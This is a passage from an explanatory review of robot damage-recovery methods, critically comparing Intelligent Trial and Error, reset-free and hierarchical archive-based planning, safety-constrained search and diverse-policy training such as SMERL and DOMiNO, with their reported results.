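Cully and colleagues tested the hexapod in six conditions. They built eight archives independently and ran the search five times with each archive in each condition, for a total of 240 runs. The table gives speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median after the search | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.36 |
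| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.18–0.31 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.24 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.21–0.33 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The undamaged robot needed 3 trials and 24 seconds. Most runs were consistent with the abstract's claim of adaptation in less than two minutes, but about one in twenty runs with a damaged robot took 134 seconds or longer.

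In one experiment, a robotic arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. The search ran with 15 archives for each of 14 combinations of joints stuck at the wrong angle or permanently offset. Each archive held about 11,000 postures, sorted by hand position. In this case, building and searching the archives used different scores. The first rewarded postures that spread the bend evenly over all the joints, and the second measured how close the hand came to the bin.

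In 12 of the 14 conditions, every run brought the hand to within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre, with a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, only 60% and 80% of runs did. The archive didn't contain the postures that would have worked in those two conditions, so no search of it could have found them. Loria overstates this result when it claims on its press page that the arm always found a way to do its task.

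### Was the comparison fair?

The hand-designed gait could not adapt, so any method that learns should beat it after the robot loses a leg. Cully and colleagues include it mainly to show that such gaits tend to fail when a leg breaks.

Cully and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, against other learning methods, in simulation because months of trials would have worn out the robot. They removed each of the six legs in turn and ran five alternative methods 480 times each. Some alternatives kept the archive but changed how the robot searched it, while others searched directly among the 36 numbers that define a gait. The table shows the median speed, in metres per second, of the best gait each method found.

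| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, gaits picked at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive, Gaussian process without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No archive, Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No archive, policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

(A policy gradient method tries small changes to a gait and moves in the direction that improved it. The version here needed 15 trials for each step, so 17 trials allowed it only one.)

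Picking gaits from the archive at random worked five times better than a sophisticated search without an archive. The average gait in an archive walked at 0.22 metres per second on the simulated intact robot, so a random pick is already a good gait, and 17 picks are likely to include one that still works after the damage. By contrast, Loria puts the number of possible settings of the 36 numbers at 10^47, and very few of them make the robot walk.

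The Gaussian process on its own did no better than random picking, since 17 trials are too few to learn how speed varies across a six-dimensional space. It helped only when it started from the simulated speeds. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from ranking the gaits well and how much from generalising between neighbours, because none of the alternatives tried the gaits in order of recorded speed without updating the predictions for the rest.

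The two methods without an archive were at a large disadvantage because they began with random gaits and no preparation, whereas building the archive had taken 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks on a 16-core computer. Their failure shows that preparing in simulation is very valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that an archive is the best way to use that preparation. A single adaptable policy trained for the same two weeks would have been a stronger baseline.

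The simulation also made the method look better than it would on a real robot, where the archive's predictions are wrong for reasons besides the damage. The researchers ran the damaged robot in a modified version of the simulator that had produced the archive, with some noise added to the speeds, so the predictions were wrong mainly because of the missing leg.

Two comparisons on hardware partly make up for this. Cully and colleagues ran an ordinary Gaussian process search over the real arm's joint angles in all 14 conditions, and in every one it reached the bin significantly less often than their own method. IEEE Spectrum's *Hexapod Figures Out How to Walk After You Chop Its Leg Off* describes an earlier recovery method that brought a hexapod to 0.18 metres per second on five legs, against 0.26 undamaged, but took about 20 minutes. The tests were separate, so the speeds are only roughly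 comparable, but the difference between 20 minutes and one minute is too large for that to matter much.

### How much the descriptor matters

Cully and colleagues built archives with other descriptors because a method that worked only with the right six descriptor numbers would be of little use to a robot facing unforeseen damage. These descriptors included the energy each leg used, the force it put on the ground, and the angle at which it landed. They also built 20 archives that each used six numbers drawn at random from the 63 in these descriptors.

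After 17 trials on a simulated robot with a missing leg, the median speed was 0.241 metres per second with the usual descriptor and 0.232 with the random ones. It was 0.204 with the worst of the deliberately chosen descriptors, each leg's share of the total force on the ground. The researchers conclude that the choice of descriptor is not critical for good results.

The medians support that conclusion, but the bad runs support it less. With the usual descriptor, 95% of runs reached at least 0.19, compared with 0.14 for random descriptors and 0.08 for the share of force. A robot recovers only once per injury and can't rely on the median, so the choice of descriptor seems to matter more than the medians suggest. The 63 numbers used for the random descriptors were also all sensible measurements of how a robot walks. Drawing from them at random tests whether an engineer needs to pick the best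 few, but not what would happen if the whole list had missed something important.

The one alternative tested on the real robot recorded how the body tilted and turned. It gave qualitatively the same results, both with the robot intact and with one leg unpowered.

### Correcting the simulator

A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, a mismatch researchers call the reality gap. Motors are weaker or floors more slippery than the model assumes, and a gait that depends on such a detail fails on the real robot. Intelligent Trial and Error does not treat this gap separately from damage. Its Gaussian process learns the difference between the speed stored in the archive and the measured speed, whether the cause is a broken leg or a bad model of friction.

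The hexapod walked more slowly in reality than in simulation even when it was undamaged. The best gait in an archive reached about 0.40 metres per second in simulation, while the search on the real intact robot typically ended at 0.32 after three trials. Some of the eight trials under damage were therefore probably spent correcting for the simulator's errors.

A robot can recover from changes in its surroundings in the same way. Loria describes how a university waxed the laboratory floor for a visit by prominent scientists. The team's well-tested gait no longer worked, so they ran the search, and the robot was walking again a few minutes later. In a more systematic test, simulated robots with one leg missing had to walk on slopes using archives built on flat ground. Between 10 degrees downhill and 10 degrees uphill, the search found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second in fewer than 15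 trials. On steeper slopes, it took longer and found slower gaits. Cully and colleagues attribute this mostly to the robot's simple controller, which could not keep the legs vertical on a hill.

The method corrects overestimates of a gait's speed much better than underestimates. When the simulator rates a gait too highly, the robot tries it, loses eight seconds and lowers the prediction, but it may never try a gait that is rated too low. With κ at 0.05 and σ at most 1, the bonus for uncertainty cannot exceed 0.05 metres per second. A gait with a recorded speed of 0.10 that would reach 0.25 on the damaged robot therefore scores at most 0.15 unless a similar gait turns out faster than predicted, and by then the search will usually have settled on another gait. A simulator that overestimates speeds is thus safer than one that underestimates them, provided the robot can carry out the extra trials.

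The depth camera's estimate of the robot's speed was 2.2% too low at the median, which hardly matters. Occasionally it was far too low, and the algorithm then rejected a good gait and looked for another. When damage made the robot flip over, the camera could report that it had travelled several metres. The researchers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero, because otherwise the algorithm might have selected flipping over as the fastest gait.

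### Replications and other controllers

*Learning and adapting quadruped gaits with the "Intelligent Trial & Error" algorithm* (Dalin, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019), a robotics workshop presentation from Mouret's group, extended the method to a four-legged robot. A more independent check came from the University of Cape Town, where engineers had built a six-legged robot for search and rescue. Its fixed gait left it unable to move if even one of its 18 motors failed.

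In *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021) used the same search and settings with a different robot and controller. Their controller plans the path of each foot and has 32 adjustable numbers. They simulated all 21 combinations of one or two failed legs, locking each failed leg in a raised position. They tested 20 archives of each of two sizes on every combination, for a total of 840 tests. The robot's usual gait lost about 0.2 metres per second when legs failed, while the gaits found by the search were significantly faster and lost little or no speed.

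Recovery was worst when the two failed legs were next to each other. The best response would be to move the remaining legs round to support the unbalanced side, but the archive contained few gaits that did this. Mailer and colleagues had built it on an intact robot and given a speed of zero to any gait in which legs collided. The search therefore discarded gaits in which a leg reached into its neighbour's space, because it would have hit the neighbour. Those gaits would have been safe once the neighbour was locked out of the way. Any archive built on an intact body may have this weakness, because some gaits work well only on a damaged one.

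They ran only six tests on the real robot, two undamaged and four with failed legs, and described them as preliminary. The damaged robot walked about twice as fast as with its usual gait. But even the undamaged robot needed 9 to 12 trials, more than the original hexapod's median under damage. The simulator had assumed a floor with good grip, but the robot's feet slipped on the laboratory carpet. These results support the claim that the method works on other robots. They also suggest that the number of trials it needs depends heavily on the quality of the simulator, and that eight trials should not be taken as typical.

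Mailer and colleagues also varied the size of the archive. For most failures, archives with 20,000 cells led to faster gaits than archives with 40,000, in about as many trials. The larger archive did better only when two adjacent legs failed, reaching a similar speed in fewer trials.

*Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, 2025) continued this work in simulation, with four archive sizes and five kinds of controller. One was the foot-path controller from 2021. Two generated rhythmic movements with oscillators or similar units. The last two were neural networks that received the current joint angles and set the next ones. The NEAT algorithm evolved one network's connections directly. The other used HyperNEAT, in which a separate network computes the strength of each connection from the positions of the joints on the body. This tends to produce regular,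 symmetrical movement.

The network evolved by NEAT, with an archive of 10,000 cells, recovered best, reaching 68% of the maximum speed when averaged over the kinds of leg failure. It also had the highest QD-score, at 0.90 on the study's scale, compared with 0.65 for HyperNEAT with an archive of the same size and 0.61 for the foot-path controller.

Pouroullis and colleagues suggest that symmetry explains the difference. A hexapod is symmetrical, and controllers that exploit this learn to walk well on six legs, but a robot with two disabled legs on one side needs an irregular gait. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it separately. The two neural networks also had an advantage over the foot-path controller because they could sense their joints, so that comparison mixes two differences. The comparison between NEAT and HyperNEAT avoids this problem because both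 networks received the same inputs.

Archives with 5,000 or 10,000 cells gave faster gaits than larger ones for every controller except one of the rhythmic ones. But every archive had the same budget of 40 million simulated trials, so the smallest had 8,000 per cell and the largest had 1,000. The larger archives might give equally fast gaits after a longer search, so this result doesn't show that damaged robots need little diversity.

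Both Cape Town studies, like the original, scored each hexapod gait on five seconds of walking in a single direction. A robot searching a collapsed building also has to turn and reach a destination.

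## How are stored behaviours used for longer tasks and several possible conditions?

Intelligent Trial and Error searches for one gait for one task and assumes that every trial begins in the same state. A robot finding its way out of a building needs several movements and must start each one from wherever the last one ended. Conditions may also differ so much from the simulated ones that a single archive describes them badly.

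### Planning with actions that have changed

In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) built an archive that holds one action for reaching each of many nearby places, whereas Cully and colleagues' archive holds many ways of walking forward. Each action lasts three seconds, and its descriptor is the robot's final position relative to its starting point. When several actions reach the same place, MAP-Elites keeps the one whose final heading best fits a smooth curve. Two runs on a simulated intact hexapod each produced about 1,500 actions.

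Entries in this kind of archive lose less of their usefulness when the robot is damaged. Suppose that after an injury the action for walking straight ahead makes the robot veer right. That action would be a failure in a search for a fast forward gait, but here the robot can still use it to turn right, provided it has learned that the action now has this effect.

The robot learns the labels with the same Gaussian process update as before, but the model now predicts movement and rotation instead of speed, and the correlation between actions is much narrower. Two actions whose stored end points lie 12 centimetres apart have a correlation of 0.37, which falls to 0.02 at 24 centimetres. One trial therefore corrects only a small part of the archive, and the robot has to learn about forward movements and turns separately.

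To choose its next action, the robot uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play Go. The planner works as follows:

1. Start from the robot's current position and follow the most promising sequence of actions examined so far.
2. Add a new action to the end of that sequence, and draw its result at random from the model's prediction. An action with an uncertain result will land in different places on different draws.
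3. Continue with random actions to estimate how good the new position is.
4. Update the average score of every action in the sequence.
5. Repeat thousands of times, then carry out only the first action of the best sequence.

After those three seconds of walking, the robot updates its model and plans again from its new position. It earns 100 points for reaching the target and loses 1,000 for hitting an obstacle, and later gains and losses count for less. Ignoring that discount, a shortcut that reaches the target in 90% of simulated runs and hits an obstacle in the other 10% averages 90 − 100 = −10 points, so the planner would take a long detour instead.

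Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues made a simulated hexapod visit 30 targets, each 3.5 metres from the last. They measured recovery as the number of actions the intact robot needed per target, divided by the number the damaged robot needed. The table shows the results on flat ground for each of the two archives.

| Damage | Planning with learned corrections | Planning with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
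| Middle leg shortened | 78%, 78% | 67%, 64% |
| Back leg shortened | 75%, 61% | 63%, 50% |
| Back leg shortened, middle leg missing | 58%, 61% | 44%, 38% |

Planning alone helps considerably, because a robot that replans every three seconds can correct its course even when its labels are wrong. Learning the new labels helped in every case. The two archives, built by the same algorithm with the same settings, gave quite different results after the back-leg injury, so recovery depends partly on luck in building the archive. On rough terrain, which the archives had never covered, recovery with learning ranged from 52% to 80%.

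Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also tested a version that had no archive and learned directly what each motor setting does. On a two-wheeled robot with a weak wheel, where an action is just two wheel speeds, this version did nearly as well, needing 26 actions per target compared with 22 with the archive. The archive helped much more on the more complicated hexapod, where an action is 36 numbers. Without it, the hexapod never reached a target in about 600 actions.

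A real hexapod without its right middle leg took a median of 13 actions per target in one arena and 18 in another, compared with 28 and 25 when it planned with the original labels. There were five runs in each arena. Thirteen actions take only 39 seconds of walking, but the robot could spend most of a minute planning each one, so recovery took longer than these counts suggest.

The tests were easier than work in a damaged building would be, because a motion capture system gave the robot its exact position and the robot had a complete map of the obstacles. The method also assumes that an action has the same effect wherever the robot starts it, which is reasonable for a robot that can stop and stand still between actions but not for one that has fallen over. The archive lacks actions that suit only a damaged body, the same gap that Mailer and colleagues found in theirs.

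### An archive for each condition

A single archive may fit the new conditions so poorly that correcting it takes too long. One answer is to simulate many possible conditions in advance and build an archive for each. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes an early version for robots that return to the start after each trial. This version performed better than both random trials and an archive that someone had chosen by hand for the wrong task.

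Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, extended this to robots that keep moving. They listed 108 combinations of leg damage and floor friction and built archives for 57 of them, picked at random. The robot does not know which condition it is in. At each step it considers the actions in all the archives and chooses the one with the highest value of

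P(next position | action, archive, observations) · P(archive | observations) · P(action)

The first factor is the probability that the action will take the robot to the next point on its route, given what it has learned so far. The second measures how well the archive has matched reality. The third rules out actions whose stored movement is far from the one required, which saves computing time.

To judge an archive, the robot compares the movement stored for each action with the movement it observed:

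ψ = exp(−k · ‖stored movement − observed movement‖²)

Here k is a positive constant. If k is 10 and distances are in metres, an error of 10 centimetres gives a score of 0.90, and an error of 50 centimetres gives 0.08. The robot averages these scores for each archive and adds a bonus, m · √(ln n / N), where n is the number of actions so far, N is the number that came from this archive, and m sets the size of the bonus. Archives that the robot has rarely used get a larger bonus, which keeps one lucky action from determining the choice of archive. The robot then divides each archive's total by the sum of all the totals to get a probability.

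The robot still corrects the labels in every archive it uses, because the real condition will seldom match any simulated one. To reflect this, Kaushik and colleagues withheld the matching archive in their tests. In 40 simulated runs with a damaged hexapod, the method did about as well as a robot that received a closely matching archive from the start. It did better than either a robot with many archives and no corrections or Reset-free Trial-and-Error with one archive. When a simulated arm pushed objects of unfamiliar shape using archives built for other shapes, the method again did better than the versions with a single archive.

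The comparison with Reset-free Trial-and-Error was rather unfavourable to the older method, though, because its one archive was picked at random. That archive might have been for different broken legs and a different floor from those in the test, whereas Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues had used an archive from an intact robot.

On a real hexapod with a blocked leg, all eight runs reached the goal within 30 actions, and the robot recovered up to 88% of the intact robot's performance, measured by the time to reach the goal. More archives make a close match more likely, but Kaushik and colleagues warn that they can also prolong the search. For example, a robot limited to 30 actions cannot try each of 57 archives.

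### Building actions from smaller actions

In *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) set out to fix a weakness of archives that store only one action for each destination. If that action relies on a broken leg, the robot has no other stored way to get there. Storing several actions for each destination would solve this, but the archive would become enormous. A grid with two numbers for the destination and one for the use of each of the six legs has 640,000 cells.

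Their Hierarchical Trial and Error algorithm divides the work between three archives, which MAP-Elites fills from the bottom up:

| Layer | What an entry does | What an entry consists of | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Moves one leg for one second | 6 motor settings | Height of the step, length of the swing, and a timing setting |
| Middle | Walks for one second | 6 references to leg movements in the bottom layer | Forward and sideways movement, and rotation |
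| Top | Walks for three seconds | 3 references to one-second walks in the middle layer | Final position |

An entry in the top layer specifies only a sequence of movements, such as 20 centimetres forward, another 20 centimetres forward, then a slight turn. It does not specify how the legs move during each second. The middle layer stores several versions of the same short walk, sorted by a secondary descriptor that records whether each leg is on the ground for more than 30% of the time. Six legs give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, though some, such as using no legs, are impossible.

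After an injury, the robot chooses a destination and then a leg pattern at every step. It chooses the destination for the next three seconds by planning over the top layer, exactly as in Reset-free Trial-and-Error. To choose the leg pattern, it uses another Gaussian process to predict how far each combination of action and leg pattern will miss its destination. It favours patterns with a small predicted error, but also gives some weight to those it knows little about. If the left middle leg is broken, the robot should soon favour patterns that keep that leg in the air.

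The hierarchy gave a better archive than the single large grid. After four million evaluations each, the grid held about 72,500 entries but reached only about 2,530 different places, while the hierarchy's top layer reached about 2,980 with better headings. The robot had the most leg patterns to choose from for short movements and few near the limits of how far it could walk in three seconds, so it has the fewest alternatives when it needs to move fast.

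Allard and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated maze with seven kinds of damage to the robot: each leg locked in the air separately, and both middle legs locked together. The table gives the number of actions needed to finish the maze across repeated runs.

| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, robot told which leg is damaged | 16 | 19 | 24 |
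| Hierarchical Trial and Error | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Reset-free Trial-and-Error, sorted by position | 22 | 28 | 40 |
| Reset-free Trial-and-Error, sorted by position and leg use | 26 | 32 | 39 |
| Adaptive prior selection, 21 archives | 34 | 39 | 48 |

In the most challenging scenarios (last column), Hierarchical Trial and Error needed 32 actions and the version sorted by position alone needed 40, which gives the headline result of 20% fewer actions. The best rival in those scenarios, the larger grid, needed 39, so the saving over it was 18%. Hierarchical Trial and Error also had 57% fewer complete failures than the version sorted by position alone. A complete failure was a run that did not finish within 80 actions, often because the robot had flipped over or got stuck in a corner. The other two rivals were slower but failed less often than that version, so the reduction in failures relative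 to them was smaller.

A robot that was told which leg had failed needed 19 actions instead of 24. Working out which legs to avoid therefore still takes about a fifth of the actions, and a cheap sensor that detects a failed leg might save more of them than a better search would.

Adaptive prior selection did surprisingly poorly. Allard and colleagues suggest that it suffered from having 21 archives instead of 57, and they also changed its planner. But a hexapod can lose one leg in 6 ways and two legs in 15, so the 21 archives presumably included one for every damage in the test. If so, having the right archive was not enough, and finding it may have taken more actions than using it saved.

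In an extended study, Allard and colleagues built a similar maze in the laboratory and removed a leg from a real hexapod. The robot had never trained with damage or outside simulation. In the most challenging cases, it needed 43% fewer actions than the best competing method, over twice the reduction seen in simulation. This is probably because having a choice of leg patterns also helps with errors in the simulator. If the robot slips on the real floor when walking one way, it can switch to another that takes it to the same place. The study's abstract reports 78% fewer complete failures, in a sentence that covers both the simulated and the real tests. The robot also adapted faster with leg patterns found by the researchers' search than with patterns picked at random, so the gain does not come only from having more patterns available.

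### A fixed archive and one backup

In all these methods the robot learns as it goes, but the test that Zuo and colleagues ran on their frozen archive allowed no learning. Each task specifies a target behaviour, a distance to travel, a tolerance for deviating from the target, and the number of times the agent may switch policy, which was one. The target behaviour combines speed with the share of time that the feet touch the ground. One task might call for fast running with short contacts, and another for slow, well-supported walking.

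The procedure runs the policy with the highest recorded reward among those whose recorded behaviour lies within the tolerance. To succeed, the policy must cover the whole distance and stay within the tolerance. If it fails, the simulator returns the robot to the start and the procedure tries one other policy from the same region. The distance already covered does not count.

Zuo and colleagues tested four simulated robots on 31 tasks each, and drew the tasks five times. The full method succeeded in every task on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They also removed one component at a time to see what the success depended on.

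| Version, on Hopper | Share of grid filled | Average reward of elites | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16% | 1,719 | 100% |
| Shared store of past experience | 11% | 1,277 | 81% |
| Critics ignored when admitting policies | 9% | 1,012 | 81% |
| No masks on the networks | 11% | 682 | 75% |
| Only the highest-reward policies refined | 14% | 667 | 75% |
| One critic for all policies | 12% | 429 | 71% |

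Success correlates closely with the average reward of the elites and hardly at all with coverage. The version that filled the least of the grid was among the best of the reduced versions. For this kind of use, a smaller archive of reliable policies seems preferable to a larger one with many weak entries, although the reduced versions differ from each other about as much as repeated runs do.

Zuo and colleagues report that, across the four robots, only their method consistently supplied both a suitable first policy and a useful backup. TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms that learn a single policy, coped with tasks close to the behaviour they had learned but had no other policy to switch to. They were bound to struggle because they had not been trained to vary their speed or footfall on request.

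A perfect score from an archive that fills 16% of the grid also suggests that the tasks mostly required behaviours the archive covered, or that the tolerance was generous. Resetting before the second attempt removes the difficulty that Reset-free Trial-and-Error was designed for. A real robot that falls under its first policy must start the second from the floor. Zuo and colleagues list switching without a reset as future work.

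### When a trial causes more damage

A damaged robot that tries unfamiliar movements can damage itself further. Papaspyros and colleagues point out that a search for speed favours extreme movements, and that a gait that was harmless on the intact robot may behave differently when the leg it relied on has failed. The iCub, the child-sized humanoid that they simulated, costs about 250,000 euros. The planner in Reset-free Trial-and-Error protects the robot only from collisions with obstacles on its map, so it would not stop the robot from slamming a damaged arm into the floor.

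Their remedy is constrained Bayesian optimisation, which predicts safety as well as performance. While building the archive, they record the total force of the robot's contacts with the ground for every gait, along with its speed. During recovery, one Gaussian process predicts speed and another predicts the safety measure, and the robot updates both after each trial. It then picks the gait with the highest value of

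ECI(x) = EI(x) · p(c₁(x) ≥ 0) · … · p(cₙ(x) ≥ 0)

EI(x) is the expected improvement, the average amount by which gait x should beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero. Each p is the probability that the gait meets one safety requirement. Suppose a violent gait has an expected improvement of 0.10 metres per second and a 20% chance of being safe, while a gentler one has an expected improvement of 0.05 and a 90% chance. Multiplying gives scores of 0.020 and 0.045, so the robot tries the gentler gait.

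The researchers simulated four kinds of damage to the iCub's shoulder, elbow and hip, and gave each method 30 trials to find a fast crawl. With ordinary Intelligent Trial and Error, about 29 of the 30 trials were unsafe. A method that treated low force as a second goal alongside speed had more than 22 unsafe trials. The constrained method had fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage, and 14 when the shoulder was locked and the elbow bent.

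Its speed advantage comes from a comparison that counted only safe gaits. A method that hardly ever tries safe gaits is almost certain to lose that comparison, so the result does not show that safety constraints make a robot faster overall.

Ten unsafe trials could still be far too many for a fragile robot. The formula lowers the score of a risky gait without forbidding it, and the first safety predictions come from a simulation of the intact body, which is least reliable for movements that involve the damaged part. The simulated iCub also could not break, whereas the first bad fall might change a real robot's body again and make everything learned so far less accurate.

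*Recovery RL* (2020) instead uses one policy for the task and another for avoiding danger. From data collected beforehand, the agent learns which situations are likely to lead to breaking the safety rules. When it enters one of them, the second policy takes over and steers it away. The task policy can then explore without weighing safety against reward at every step. In a simulated test, a robot arm learned to pull one block out from among others without toppling them, by nudging it clear before grasping it. The method would be harder to apply to a robot that has just lost a leg, because its data about dangerous situations would all date from before the injury.

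## Is it diversity that makes recovery possible?

The single best policy for one set of conditions can depend on many details of those conditions, and a change to any of these details may ruin it. The argument for storing diverse behaviours is that other solutions to the same task depend on other details, as the hexapod's gaits relied on different legs. Allard and colleagues claim more generally that the more ways a robot has to carry out a skill, the better its chances of adapting.

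A successful recovery doesn't prove this claim. An archive also gives a robot more policies to try, and some of them might have survived the change even if nobody had looked for variety. For diversity itself to help, four things have to be true:

- The task has several good solutions.
- Those solutions depend on different features of the world.
- The search finds them and keeps them apart, so its descriptor must register the differences that matter.
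- The change leaves at least one of them working well enough to be useful.

Legged robots usually have several good solutions. The hexapod's archive held thousands of usable gaits. Researchers have also trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand in ten visibly different ways, including on either leg, while requiring each way to earn at least 90% of the best possible score. But a robot in a building with a single exit has no second route to store. The other three conditions are harder to meet, and most of the evidence concerns them.

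### Policies that fail together

Suppose that each stored policy has a probability p of surviving a particular change, and that each survives or fails independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n policies survives is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, ten policies give a 65% chance and fifty give 99.5%. Numbers like these make a large archive look almost infallible.

Now suppose the policies fall into five groups, and all the policies in a group survive or fail together because they rely on the same leg or the same patch of floor. Each group still has a 10% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one policy works is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, however many policies the archive holds.

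| Policies stored | Chance that one survives, all independent | Chance that one survives, five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 65% | 41% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 41% |

Five more groups would raise the figure from 41% to 65%, which could not be done by adding policies to the existing groups. Some changes also make every policy fail. If 30% of the changes a robot might face do this, no archive can give it more than a 70% chance of recovery.

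Policies that fail together do make the search shorter. A robot that can identify the five groups needs at most five trials to find out whether any policy works, because one failure rules out a whole group. With fifty independent policies, one failure doesn't help predict whether the others will fail, and the robot needs about ten trials on average. Intelligent Trial and Error depends on groups that fail together. An archive for recovery therefore needs many groups, and the descriptor has to make them easy to recognise.

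### Training several policies that are all nearly optimal

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, turned the argument into a training method. They wanted a set of policies Π whose best member does as well as possible in the worst environment the agent might meet:

max over Π of [ min over environments M′ of ( max over π in Π of R(π, M′) ) ]

Here R(π, M′) is the total reward that policy π earns in environment M′. The agent trains in only one environment, so it cannot compute this. Kumar and colleagues replace it with a goal that needs only the training environment:

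maximise I(τ; z), subject to R(π_z) ≥ R* − ε for every z

As in DIAYN, π_z is the policy that a single network produces for skill number z. I(τ; z) is the mutual information between the skill number and the trajectory τ, the resulting sequence of states and actions. R* is the best achievable reward, and ε is how far below it a policy may fall. The method is called structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, or SMERL.

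In practice, each policy receives the task reward. It also receives DIAYN's reward for being recognisable, multiplied by a weight α, but only while its total task reward is within ε of the best, a condition that DIAYN itself doesn't impose. If the best total is 1,000 and ε is 100, a policy that earns 850 receives only the task reward, while one that earns 950 receives both.

Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee for changes that meet two conditions. The policy that is best after the change must have been within ε of the best before it, and it must produce the same trajectories in both environments. The second condition is a precise version of the idea that a solution does not depend on what changed. A new obstacle on the shortest path meets both conditions if a slightly longer path avoids it.

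For any such change, the policy that is best afterwards was already nearly optimal in the training environment. The proof also establishes the converse, that every nearly optimal policy is the best one for some change of this kind. An agent that has learned all the nearly optimal policies therefore already has the best policy for every change that the conditions allow.

The word "all" makes the guarantee hard to apply. The proof assumes discrete states and actions, and its last step needs at least as many skill numbers as there are nearly optimal deterministic policies. An environment with only 20 states and two actions in each has more than a million deterministic policies, and a fair share of them could be nearly optimal. The main experiments used five policies on robots with continuous movements, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though it does explain why the approach is reasonable.

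Serious injuries may also fall outside the conditions, because a gait that works well on an injured body can work poorly on a healthy one. The hexapod's best stored gait walked at about 0.40 metres per second in simulation, and the average one at 0.22. Requiring every gait to come within 10% of the best, the margin used in SMERL's main tests, would set the minimum at 0.36 and exclude much of that archive. Kumar and colleagues expect SMERL to work for local changes, such as a few new obstacles, and to fail when the best policy for the new conditions performed well below the best policy in training.

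### What happened to the individual policies

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, and a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. They changed the conditions by adding an obstacle, briefly pushing on one joint, or disabling motors for a while. The agent tried each of its five policies once and kept the best.

In all nine combinations of robot and change, SMERL did as well as or better than both a single policy trained with the standard algorithm SAC and a set of five SAC policies trained without any reward for diversity. The five policies had the same number of trials as SMERL, so SMERL's advantage over them should come from diversity. But they also beat the single policy in eight of the nine combinations, so part of the benefit came from having several policies to choose from.

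The averages come from only three training runs. Kumar and colleagues chose ε and α by testing on the half-cheetah with one height of obstacle, so obstacles were not entirely unforeseen for that robot. In most tests, every method failed under the largest changes.

They also report how each of SMERL's five policies did in a single training run, so readers can see whether the policies failed separately or together. The table gives rewards for two of the robots, where higher is better.

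| Robot and strength of push | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, none | 664 | 658 | 613 | 630 | 631 |
| Hopper, 90 | 191 | 547 | 633 | 605 | 635 |
| Walker, none | 894 | 855 | 794 | 854 | 856 |
| Walker, 70 | 475 | 514 | 28 | 55 | 6 |
| Walker, 90 | 35 | 39 | 30 | 122 | 3 |

Diversity made recovery possible for the hopper. Its best policy lost 71% of its reward under the hardest push shown, while policies 3 and 5 were unaffected. Keeping policy 5 as a backup had no downside in normal use, and switching to it gave up only about 5% of the original reward.

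The walker's policies also differed, and under a push of strength 70 two of them kept more than half their reward while three collapsed. At 90 all five collapsed. The policies were as diverse as before, but the stronger push disrupted something they all relied on. Diversity protects against some changes and not others, so a claim that an archive is "diverse enough" needs to specify which changes it covers.

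In the half-cheetah experiment with an obstacle, having several policies clearly gave no benefit. Policy 5 was the best of the five without an obstacle and remained the best at every height tested. A backup policy helps only if the change in conditions alters which policy is best.

### Trading quality for diversity

SMERL rewards policies for being recognisable, and two policies can be easy to tell apart while moving in almost the same way. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, measure the distance between behaviours instead. Each policy i has a list of average features ψᵢ, which in their experiments are the positions and velocities of the robot's joints. DOMiNO trains a set of policies to maximise

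½ Σ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖²

while every policy earns at least a share α of the best possible reward. The minimum picks out each policy's nearest neighbour, so a policy gains nothing from being far from most of the set if it has one close copy.

At each step, policy i receives a diversity reward of

φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where φ(s, a) is the list of features at that moment and j is the nearest neighbour. Suppose that the only feature is the height of the body, and that policy i averages 1.2 metres while its neighbour averages 1.0. The reward is then 0.2 times the current height, which encourages policy i to stand taller still and move further away from its neighbour. If a policy falls below the required share α, the algorithm automatically gives more weight to the task reward. A second version multiplies the diversity reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is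 a target. The push fades to nothing at the target distance and reverses beyond it.

Lowering α produced more diverse sets, because there are more ways to do a task moderately well than to do it almost perfectly. The user therefore has to decide how much worse a backup may perform under normal conditions. Zahavy and colleagues point out that pushing policies apart is not a convex problem, so the convergence results that inspired their algorithm do not apply to it, and they rely on experiments instead.

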